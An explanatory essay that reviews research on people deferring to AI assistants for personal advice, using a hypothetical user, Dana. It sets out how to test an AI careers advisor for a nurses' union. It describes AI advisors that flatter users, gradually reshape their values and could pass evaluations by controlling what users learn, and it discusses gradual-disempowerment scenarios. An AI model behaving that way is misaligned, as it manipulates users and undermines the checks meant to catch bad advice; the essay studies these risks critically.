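A growing habit is easier to see in one person's conversation history. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) collected such histories, along with public chat logs, and sorted people's personal questions by what they wanted the AI to do. In an "oracle" question, the person asks the AI to supply the interpretation, verdict, decision or text. In the alternative, the person asks for help in producing their own. The researchers describe four pairs of roles, shown here with questions Dana might ask.

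| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Is my sister jealous of me?" | Contextualizer: "Why might my sister have gone quiet?" |
| Judging | Evaluator: "Is it selfish to move away from my mother?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see this?" |
| Choosing | Decision-maker: "Should I take the course?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
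| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write my resignation letter." | Editor: "Make my letter shorter." |

In two public datasets, more than 90% of personal questions about understanding and judging were oracle questions. Questions about choosing and writing were split more evenly.

Two sources suggest that oracle use is growing, though the second is weaker. In public ChatGPT logs from February 2023 to May 2024, requests for interpretations and verdicts grew as a share of personal questions, while requests for options shrank. The second source, which extends to August 2026, is about 140,000 messages from 52 Americans who donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories. Oracle questions rose steadily as a share of their personal questions. These donors may not resemble other users, because the researchers recruited people who already used AI regularly for personal matters, and only 52 of the 139 who qualified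 completed the study. The models also changed a great deal over those years, which may have changed what people thought was worth asking.

The wording of a question is weak evidence of deference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people asked, not what they did with the answers. Dana would also ask her sister "Should I take the course?", and she might argue with either her sister or the assistant about the answer. The UK trial described earlier suggests that people often follow the answers, but it didn't connect this to how they worded their questions.

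The donors knew little about their own habits. Before seeing the analysis, they ranked the roles by how often they thought they used each, and only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most frequent one. Overall, decision-maker ranked first in the data but fourth in the self-reports, while deliberator ranked second to last in the data but second in the self-reports. The survey's wording may have contributed, because it described oracle use as "Tell me what to think or do", which few people would be eager to pick, and the alternative as "Help me work it out myself". Even so, the errors were large, and people who don't realise they have stopped making their own decisions have no reason to start again.

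After seeing the analysis, 23 donors said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right, and 4 wanted to use it more. Nineteen said they intended to ask it for fewer verdicts. The study had no follow-up to check whether they did.

Cheng and colleagues also studied two possible causes in an experiment where 520 people each discussed an upcoming personal decision with an AI. Some knew it was an AI, while others believed it was another participant because it was playing a person. Oracle questions made up 20% of messages in the first group and 11% in the second. Part of the habit therefore seems to come from what people expect of an AI, although the AI may also have written differently when playing a person. Among those who knew they were talking to an AI, people who described AI with warmer metaphors were more likely to ask for a verdict.

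The other study used records from a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people talked to an AI that flattered them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one that did neither. Oracle questions made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering AI, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The differences are small, so training an assistant to push back may protect Dana from flattery without making her less inclined to ask it for verdicts. Over the three weeks, people increasingly asked the flattering AI for interpretations and the challenging one for judgments of right and wrong.

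### Evidence that skills decline

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by using AI comes from medicine. "Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy" (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced software for spotting growths during colonoscopies. It includes only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced the software and in 22.4% in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, so they had already learned to find adenomas unaided.

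The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors to the software at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the decline. Randomised experiments have found related effects among learners. In "Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning" (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better while they had it, but on an exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar result among 52 programmers in "How AI Impacts Skill Formation" (2026). After learning an unfamiliar programming tool, those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67%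 for those who hadn't.

The students and programmers failed to gain a skill, while the doctors seem to have lost one. Either could happen to Dana. At 41, she has had plenty of practice at making her own decisions, but someone who has consulted an assistant since age fifteen may never get that practice.

The colonoscopy evidence may apply only partly to judgment about one's own life. Doctors perform thousands of colonoscopies, and each either reveals an adenoma or doesn't. Dana will choose a career only a few times, so she has no well-practised skill at it to lose. But good decisions also depend on things she does every day, such as noticing that a shift has left her bored rather than tired, or taking a vague doubt seriously. If doctors look less carefully when software is helping them detect adenomas, Dana might pay less attention to her own reactions when an assistant is always available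 to interpret them.

That is a plausible extension, but nobody has shown that people become worse at judging their own lives after years of using an assistant. A decline would be hard to measure, and hard for Dana to notice, because there is seldom an agreed right answer. Using an assistant might even improve people's judgement. After the chatbot interviews by Klingefjord and colleagues, people reported a clearer idea of what mattered to them. The mathematics experiment suggests that much depends on whether the assistant gives answers or helps people find them.

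### When reliance is reasonable

Much reliance is harmless. Most patients can't check a diagnosis and would be foolish to insist on their own. Sharma and colleagues say that neither deference nor the loss of a skill has to disempower anyone. Few people who use satellite navigation can steer by the stars, but they can still get where they want to go. On this view, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her, or to act on it. By that test, Dana can safely forget how to calculate her pension, but it would be much worse for her to lose the ability to tell whether a job bores her.

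The navigation example assumes that the satellites keep working. *The Code That Binds Us* (2024) warns that assistants may create material dependence without enough commitment to their users' needs. If the company withdraws the product or triples the price, Dana may need the skill after all.

A patient can be right to trust a doctor whose reasoning she doesn't follow, because licensing boards and colleagues check doctors' work and survival statistics measure the results. Doctors also advise on a limited subject and see most patients a few times a year. An assistant that Dana asks about everything every night has far more influence on what she cares about, and no statistics show whether its advice about careers or sisters is good.

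Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to encourage people to rely on it when this would be bad for them. It accepts reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection". A user who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

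This criterion is sensible for most requests. If Dana has the assistant do her pension arithmetic, she would endorse that on reflection, and the arithmetic has hardly affected the values she would reflect with. The criterion is weaker if she has brought the assistant every significant choice for five years. She might think carefully about her reliance and conclude that it has made her braver and happier. But if the assistant has taught her to see her old caution as cowardice, she is judging her reliance by a standard the assistant gave her.

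Anthropic could reply that "on reflection" means more than asking Dana how she feels about it, and includes her learning how the assistant had influenced her. That helps, because she might be uneasy if she read through five years of conversations and saw how often it asked what she was afraid of. The donors' reactions suggest that such facts can matter. But she would still be judging the record with her present values, and might feel only gratitude. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote significant parts of the constitution, argued in his earlier essay that there are many ways to reflect and perhaps no single correct one. A dependent person may well reach a different answer if she reflects with the assistant's help than if she reflects with her sister's.

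One could instead ask how a desire developed. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), the philosopher John Christman proposed, roughly, that a desire is a person's own only if she wouldn't have resisted its development had she been paying attention at the time. Someone could describe the next five years to Dana before she begins: she will talk to the assistant most nights, it will keep asking about her fears, and she will end up caring much less about security. If she would object, her later approval shouldn't settle the matter.

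But Dana's earlier self shouldn't have a veto either. A timid person might object in advance to becoming bold, yet be better off once she is. People who become parents also end up with different values from the ones they started with. The evidence that a change was good for Dana is stronger if her earlier self would have accepted the process, her later self approves of the result, and someone who has known her throughout thinks she is doing well. If these three judgments conflict, the assistant has grounds to encourage her to rely on it less, even though she is content.

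The constitution's criterion also requires the assistant to guess what a person would endorse, usually from a few messages. The assistant could ask instead. At the start, Dana could say which decisions she wants to keep making herself, and the assistant could remind her when she begins to hand them over. She could still change the list, but she would do so knowingly.

### Comparing the remedies

An assistant could reduce dependence by asking for the user's view first, or by keeping quiet when she doesn't need advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested both with 1,096 online participants. Each participant read descriptions of 50 people accused of crimes and estimated how likely each defendant was to break the conditions of pretrial release. The researchers knew what had happened in each case.

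All participants first gave their own estimate. Some then always saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise theirs. Others saw it only when a second program, trained on earlier participants' mistakes, predicted that the algorithm's estimate would be more accurate than theirs. In the table, more accurate estimates score higher, up to a maximum of 1.

| Advice | How often people saw it | Accuracy score | How often they adopted it exactly when it differed from their estimate |
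|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 100% | 0.770 | 31% |
| Only when likely to help | 37% | 0.781 | 74% |

Selective advice led to slightly better estimates than constant advice, although people saw it barely a third as often. Giving advice at random times didn't work as well, so the benefit came from choosing the right moments.

Constant advice also changed the estimates people made before seeing the algorithm's. The algorithm never estimated anyone's risk as zero. People who received no advice did so in 10.5% of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. Those who received selective advice still gave zeros in 11% of cases, but those who always saw the algorithm's estimate almost entirely stopped. So within 50 cases, people who received constant advice had learned to copy a weakness of the algorithm, and asking for their own estimate first didn't prevent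 this.

The constant-advice group's first estimates matched or beat the algorithm's more often than those of people who never saw it, so the group hadn't simply got worse. The participants were lay people making quick predictions about strangers, but the experiment is still some of the clearest evidence that an advisor can influence the judgment meant to check it.

Selective advice is harder to provide for Dana. Noti and Chen could train their program because they knew which estimates had been right, but nobody has such records for career decisions. The assistant could instead follow a rough rule of answering factual questions whenever she asks, but withholding its opinion on her values until she has given her own. Advising rarely carries a risk, however. Noti and Chen found that people adopted the selective advice far more readily, and that people who happened to receive advice less often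 generally gave it more weight. If rare advice seems more authoritative, Dana may check it less, and an error in it could do more damage.

It takes little time for the assistant to ask Dana for her view first, and her answer gives her a record to compare with the advice. Before discussing the course, she could write two sentences about what she is inclined to do and why. If after a year her first view always matches the assistant's, she has either learned from it or begun to imitate it. She can look for the difference by checking whether she can still give reasons that the assistant hasn't given her. A drawback is that people who want a quick answer will type anything to get it.

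Developers can also make answers less directive. Cheng and colleagues found that telling a model that the user wanted to work the matter out herself made it supply fewer ready-made interpretations and decisions. But it is hard to know when a user wants this. When the models had to guess the user's goal, the three commercial ones assumed about half the time that people wanted a fast answer. In a test with 200 people, participants preferred ready-made answers overall, but chose the less directive ones when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. A company that trains on immediate preferences will therefore tend to produce models that give ready-made answers.

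Periods without the assistant would show more directly what Dana can still do. The Polish study revealed a decline only because doctors sometimes worked without the software. Pilots face a similar problem, and in 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to have them fly manually more often. In "The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit" (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their handling of the controls had mostly survived years of automation, but their mental skills had declined more, and they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising when an instrument had failed.

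Dana could decide everything without asking the assistant for one week a month, beginning with choices where a mistake would do little harm. This seems worth trying with some care, though it is untested as a remedy for reliance on personal advice. Timing also matters, since one of the donors noticed that they handed decisions to AI mainly when under stress and preferred to work things out themselves once life returned to normal. Taking the assistant away from someone who is in a crisis and has nobody else to talk to could do real harm. Among the conversations with moderate or severe reliance that Sharma and colleagues examined, about a quarter involved people whose other support had collapsed.

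Several advisors can catch errors that Dana no longer catches herself. If two advisors are each wrong in 10% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in only 1%. If each is wrong in 40%, both are wrong in 16%. But if the advisors are two AI assistants, each wrong in 10% of cases, and half of the first one's errors come from training text that caused the same errors in the second, both are wrong in at least 5% of cases, and their agreement will wrongly reassure her.

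A second assistant may not solve the circularity problem, because it will probably accept Dana's description of herself as a recovering coward. Her sister may say that Dana was never a coward and used to enjoy a settled life. The sister can be wrong, and she may have her own reasons for wanting Dana to stay. But she remembers what Dana cared about before the assistant had any influence, and can judge this more independently than the assistant or Dana can now. Of these remedies, only keeping such people involved directly addresses the change in values. The others mainly help Dana check advice and stay in practice.

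### When many people rely on the same few systems

Dana's sister is a useful check only if she has views of her own. If she asks the same assistant the same questions, she may only repeat its opinion to Dana.

Suppose again that advisors are wrong in 10% of cases. If a million people consult a million separate advisors about the same question, about 100,000 of them get bad advice, and the rest can tell them so. If they all consult one assistant that gives everyone the same answer, they all get bad advice on about one question in ten. The average error rate is the same, but there may be few people left who think differently enough to notice the mistake.

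Advice that is good for one person can also turn out badly if everyone follows it. An assistant might reasonably advise one exhausted nurse to retrain for a profession with a staff shortage. If it gives fifty thousand nurses the same advice, the shortage will disappear before most of them graduate, and the wards they left will be worse off. Cheng and colleagues add that when many people defer to a few systems on personal questions, the companies providing those systems gain disproportionate influence over people's values.

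Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a much larger loss of control in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because they need people to work, create and take part. As AI takes over these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want, and people would have fewer ways to make them respond. This could happen without any AI seizing power. Each replacement could look sensible by itself because the AI was cheaper or did the job better.

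*Who's in Charge?*, which shares two authors with the paper, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, suggests how reliance on advice might contribute. Sharma and colleagues argue that people will compete with others who work closely with AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those who work closely with AI do more work but express their own values less, and still win the jobs and audiences, a growing share of the economy and culture will develop in ways nobody quite chose.

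This last argument is speculative. The study found severe potential for disempowerment in a tiny share of conversations, mostly about private life, and didn't measure what anybody produced at work. People could also use assistants to understand institutions better and argue with them more effectively, which would slow the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Their argument about replacing workers doesn't depend on personal advice. But if institutions began to drift away from what people want, people would need to recognise this and object, and those who took their idea of a good life from an assistant would be less likely to see anything wrong.

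## Testing whether an AI advisor does its job

Dana can keep notes on how she uses the assistant, but she can't find out how the same years would have gone without it. An assessor can estimate this by comparing many people who had the assistant with similar people who didn't. Suppose a nurses' union is thinking of offering its members an assistant for career decisions and hires an assessor to evaluate it. Nobody has a list of right answers to nurses' career questions, so the assessor has to use indirect measures.

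### Five measures and how a bad advisor could pass them

The easiest measure is approval at the time. The assessor asks nurses straight after a conversation whether the advice was clear, helpful and worth coming back for. Approval matters because an advisor that people can't stand won't help anyone. But flattery raises approval, and approval may have little to do with what people go on to do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI much more trustworthy than the human advisors, by 0.92 standard deviations. The AI affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, and the human advisors did so in 47%. Yet the final donations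 didn't differ significantly between the groups.

Counting how many people follow the advice shows how much influence the assistant has, but not whether the influence is good. An assistant can score well by recommending what people were going to do anyway, or by offering only easy suggestions, such as making a list. People do seem to pay some attention to quality. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. But they could still follow an assistant that argues well for a bad option.

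Well-being some weeks later is closer to what the union cares about, but people tend to ask for advice when they feel low, and many would have recovered without it. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had used a chatbot scored 9.84 points lower on a measure of distress a month later. Scores in the control group fell by 7.26 points, so the chatbot can account for only about 2.6 points of the improvement. An assistant could also score well by talking people out of hard choices. Three weeks after deciding, Dana would probably be calmer if she had stayed in her job than if she had enrolled, whichever is better for her in the long run.

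Reflective endorsement, described earlier as endorsement after the person learns more, is the test closest to the idea of an ideal advisor. But a bad advisor can pass it by choosing what the person learns, or by gradually changing the values they judge with. People also like to think they chose well, so some will endorse almost anything they have already done.

The last measure is how well people judge new cases without the AI. A low score suggests that they have become dependent on the assistant in a way that usage counts can't show. But an assistant whose advice everyone ignored would score perfectly, because it would leave their judgment intact. A low score can therefore be a reason for the union to reject an assistant, but a high score isn't enough reason to adopt one.

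### Running the test

Before anyone gets help, every nurse, including those who won't get advice, should write down what she is inclined to do, her reasons and how sure she is. She should also fill in a well-being survey and judge a few practice cases, to give the assessor a baseline for her later answers. Maier and colleagues asked for a first preference only from people who were about to receive advice, so the group without advice also differed in not having committed to a figure.

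Recording the person's first view lets the assessor look separately at the cases where the assistant disagreed with that view. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve someone's independent judgment only when it contradicts that judgment. They also count the time people spend resolving the contradiction against the value of the advice. If the assistant disagrees with Dana ten times and she changes her mind twice, the assessor should ask whether those two changes were worth the time she spent on all ten disagreements.

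The assessor should also ask nurses which kind of help they would prefer, then assign them at random regardless of their answers. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used this design with people who wanted to talk about an emotional experience to a human or an AI listener. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better. If the union let nurses pick, the assistant's ratings would come mostly from nurses already inclined to like it.

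One group of nurses would discuss their careers with the assistant and another with a human adviser. A third would chat with the same AI about a hobby. Without this third group, the assessor might mistake the pleasure of talking for the benefit of advice. In a trial by Luettgau and colleagues that made this comparison, people who received personal advice were no better off weeks later than people who had chatted about hobbies. A fourth group could fill in a questionnaire. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who had set goals with a chatbot felt barely more accountable two weeks later than people who had used a questionnaire.

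The human advisers have to be people a nurse might consult. Those in Maier and colleagues' experiment were other online participants, who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, while the AI wrote 525. Only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human. The AI's higher ratings are therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with an experienced careers adviser or with Dana's sister.

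The assessor also needs to test the assistant in real conversations, because its answers to direct questions may not predict the advice it gives there. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested donating an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

The assessor should follow up several times, perhaps the same evening and then after three weeks, six months and two years. Early benefits often shrink. The breakup chatbot's advantage was smaller after a month than after a week, and in the goal-setting study the chatbot group's lead over the control group in willingness to recommend the chatbot fell from 0.86 standard deviations to 0.32 in two weeks. Other effects take longer to appear. A nurse who enrols in a two-year course, for example, can't say much about her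 new job after three weeks. The assessor should also keep surveying nurses who stop using the assistant, because if the unhappy ones drop out of the results, the average will rise even if no one's life has improved.

After six months, the assessor takes the assistant away for a few weeks and gives every group new cases to judge. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) includes an experiment of this kind, in which 168 people did a reading task. After the AI was removed, the people who had used it solved 76% of the problems on average, while the control group solved 89% and skipped fewer.

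Unlike a reading problem, Dana's decision may not have a correct answer. The assessor can partly get around this by writing cases with known faults. For example, a college brochure might quote the average salary of only those graduates who found work, and Dana has to spot what is missing. She could also predict things about her own life that the assessor can check, such as whether she will keep up two evenings of study a week until June. Or she could judge the same course twice, a week apart, described first as having a 40% drop-out rate and then as having a 60% completion rate, so the assessor can see whether her choice changes.

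These tests are worth repeating a few weeks later, still without the assistant. If the scores recover, the nurses were probably out of practice or annoyed at losing a tool. A lasting gap would be much more worrying. Nurses who are in a crisis and have no other support should keep the assistant throughout, even though this makes the results less complete.

### Checking endorsement without the AI's help

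If the assistant supplies the new information, the assessor is relying on it to check its own advice. It may leave out the day ward again, and Dana will endorse the advice for the same reason as before.

Careers advisers who haven't seen the assistant's advice could write a fact sheet for each common decision. For Dana's decision about retraining, it would cover costs, completion rates, other jobs she could apply for, and accounts from people who retrained and people who stayed. With her permission, a human reader could also go through her conversations and list what the assistant left out and what it kept bringing up. Another company's AI could do this work faster, but it might miss the same things.

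Dana then has a week to think without the assistant. An interviewer who doesn't know which group she was in asks whether she still thinks the advice was good, and why. The interviewer can compare her answer with the reasons she wrote down at the start. If she has dropped her old worry about security, the interviewer should ask what changed her mind. It is a better sign if she cites a new fact about the mortgage than if she repeats a phrase that appears forty times in her conversations with the assistant.

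The assessor could also give the fact sheet to a random half of the nurses. If those who read it approve of the advice much less often than the others, the others' approval depended on not knowing those facts.

The other check is whether nurses can recognise bad advice at all. The assessor can show them sound and flawed advice to a fictional colleague, without saying which is which, since giving them bad advice about their own lives would be wrong. This would give an estimate of how much bad advice they would endorse, for which the earlier calculation about Dana's endorsement used an invented figure. The estimate would be rough, because people may find it easier to see the flaws in a stranger's plans than in their own.

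### How many people the test needs

Researchers often report how far apart two groups are as a standardised difference, $d$. This is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The average person in the better group scores higher than about 58% of the other group if $d$ is 0.2, and 54% if $d$ is 0.1.

Trials commonly aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. They also commonly use a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference in either direction. With equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

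$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because $d$ is squared, halving the difference requires four times as many people.

| Standardised difference | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 175 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 | about 6,280 |

Advice is likely to have small average effects, even when it matters a great deal to some people. Suppose good advice raises nurses' well-being by 0.4 standard deviations when it changes their decision, and does nothing otherwise. If it changes the decision of one nurse in four, the average effect is 0.1 standard deviations. A trial with 200 people per group would detect that effect only about one time in six. Otherwise it would show no significant difference, and readers might conclude that the advice was useless. A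 trial of this size could also miss a small harm.

In Maier and colleagues' study, people who talked to the AI gave £25.80 on average, and people who got no advice gave £30.40. The gap is about 0.19 standard deviations. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take more than 400 people per group, and the study had about 140. It is therefore unclear whether the AI made people less generous, and the researchers' own analysis found only weak evidence that it made no difference.

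If 28% of nurses drop out before the last survey, the union has to recruit about 540 per group, or nearly 2,200 across four groups, to end up with 390 per group. Measuring well-being at the start and adjusting for it would cut the required sample roughly in half if people's first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7.

### What existing tests have measured

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, compared AI with some of the best free human advice online. They took 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each post, they collected the top-rated comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters were 161 people who worked in teaching, coaching, counselling or human resources, and they didn't know where each reply came from. The researchers call these raters experts but acknowledge that they may not technically qualify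 as such.

The raters ranked both models' replies above the Reddit comments. The gap widened when they considered which advice would help most over several months. In a follow-up, 49 raters liked human advice that an AI had edited best overall, though the edits nearly tripled the comments' average length.

This tests whether onlookers approved of the advice at the time, and nobody asked the people who had written the posts. The ranking for long-term benefit was a guess about the future. In a small check on 20 newer posts, three of the researchers rated GPT-4o's replies as more likely to be effective than the top comments, by 5.98 to 4.73 out of 7. But they also thought its replies were aimed more at pleasing the person than at being objective, by 5.03 to 3.45. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure behavior or well-being. They also didn't test informed endorsement or unaided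 judgment.

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, measured students' well-being over six weeks. They randomly gave half of 486 American students access to Flourish, an app whose chatbot talks to users about their feelings and suggests activities such as keeping a journal. At the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it, by 0.33 standard deviations. They also did better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or academic confidence.

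Two authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The authors without such ties ran recruitment and data collection, and the team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data. These safeguards help, but the union should still want someone independent to repeat the trial.

The trial's design also has weaknesses. The control group got no alternative activity, so the benefit may have come from attention or from expecting to feel better. Only 74% of the app group and 70% of the control group answered the last survey. That left about 175 students per group, just enough to detect a difference of 0.3 reliably, and trials this small tend to exaggerate the effects they find. Students reported their own use of the app, and the paper's figures are somewhat inconsistent. It gives an average of 3.49 days a week, but its two-week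 totals imply between 2.3 and 2.9. The trial also recorded how many activities students completed, which partly measures how much advice they followed, and collected their comments on the app. It did not measure informed endorsement or judgment without the app.

A third source of evidence is how people use assistants in ordinary life. In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot in which three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), each studied roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. METR studied coding, so its work has little bearing on personal advice.

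The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. These were most common when people wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction with Claude assisting, and they usually adapted what it wrote. In the Oxford group's early results, users were more likely to push back when Claude disagreed with them and to seem satisfied when it simply helped.

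These findings provide hints about approval and how people use the output, but nothing about the other three measures. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Claude sorted the conversations into groups, and the researchers saw only summaries of those groups. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading categories. Each study also used a separate sample from a fixed period, so the researchers couldn't follow users long enough to learn whether the advice worked. The data would be more useful for choosing which questions to include in a trial.

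| Test | Approval at the time | Advice followed | Well-being weeks later | Informed endorsement | Judgment without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Yes, by onlookers | No | No | No | No |
| Cachia and colleagues | Comments afterwards | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Outside research on Claude | Hints only | Hints only | No | No | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Yes | Yes, self-reported | Yes | No | No |
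| Maier and colleagues | Yes | Yes, through donations | No | No | No |

The two empty columns matter most to the argument for an AI that only advises, because that argument depends on people being able to recognise bad advice and manage without the advisor. Two other experiments tested something similar, but neither involved decisions about people's own lives. The simulated shopping study described earlier asked people to rate the advice again after they learned how their purchase had turned out, and the reading experiment took the AI away.

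### When to restrict or withdraw an advisor

The assessor should decide what would count as failure before seeing any results, or the union will be tempted to explain a bad one away. These signs would justify at least restricting the assistant:

- Nurses approve of the advice at the time, but many change their minds after reading the independent fact sheet.
- They accept flawed advice about the fictional colleague nearly as often as sound advice, and more often than nurses who never had the assistant.
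- Their judgment without the assistant is worse than that of nurses who talked to a human adviser, and it doesn't recover within a few weeks.
- Their well-being is lower than in the hobby group at two follow-ups in a row.
- They increasingly avoid asking other people.

The last sign needs careful interpretation. In a 28-day study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. For someone with nobody else to talk to, a growing willingness to use AI may be reasonable. It is more worrying in someone like Dana, whose sister is one of the few people who could tell her that the assistant has changed her.

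Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Luettgau and colleagues therefore counted how many participants crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, and found similar rates with and without personal advice. But rare harms are hard to detect this way. If 7% of people would get worse anyway and the assistant raised this to 9%, a trial would need about 2,900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The assessor shouldn't wait for statistical evidence before having someone read the conversations of every nurse who gets much worse. If the assistant plainly contributed to several cases, the union should withdraw the assistant while investigating.

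Restricting the assistant is often enough for milder problems. If nurses can spot bad advice about pensions but not about whether to leave the profession, the assistant could keep answering factual questions but stop recommending careers. Withdrawing it makes more sense if the harm is severe, or if the problem comes back after the company says it has fixed it.

The measures will sometimes conflict, and averaging them into one score would let high approval make up for poor judgment. Informed endorsement should usually count for more than approval, because the nurse knows more when she gives it. It should often count for more than well-being at six months too. Suppose Dana enrolls and six months later is tired and short of money, but has read the fact sheet and still thinks the advice was right. A survey of her mood would count the advice as a failure, even though she may have made the trade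 she wanted.

A nurse's endorsement of the assistant is weaker evidence that its advice is good if her judgment has declined, for example if she can no longer see what is wrong with the brochure. The hardest conflict is between well-being and unaided judgment, when nurses are happier with the assistant but worse at deciding without it. The union could ask nurses which decisions they would accept that trade-off for, preferably before they start using the assistant.

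Removing the assistant also has drawbacks. If the union has one careers adviser for ten thousand members, most nurses will never see her. The assistant may still be worth keeping for the questions it handles well if it does somewhat worse than she does but clearly better than a form or a chat about hobbies.
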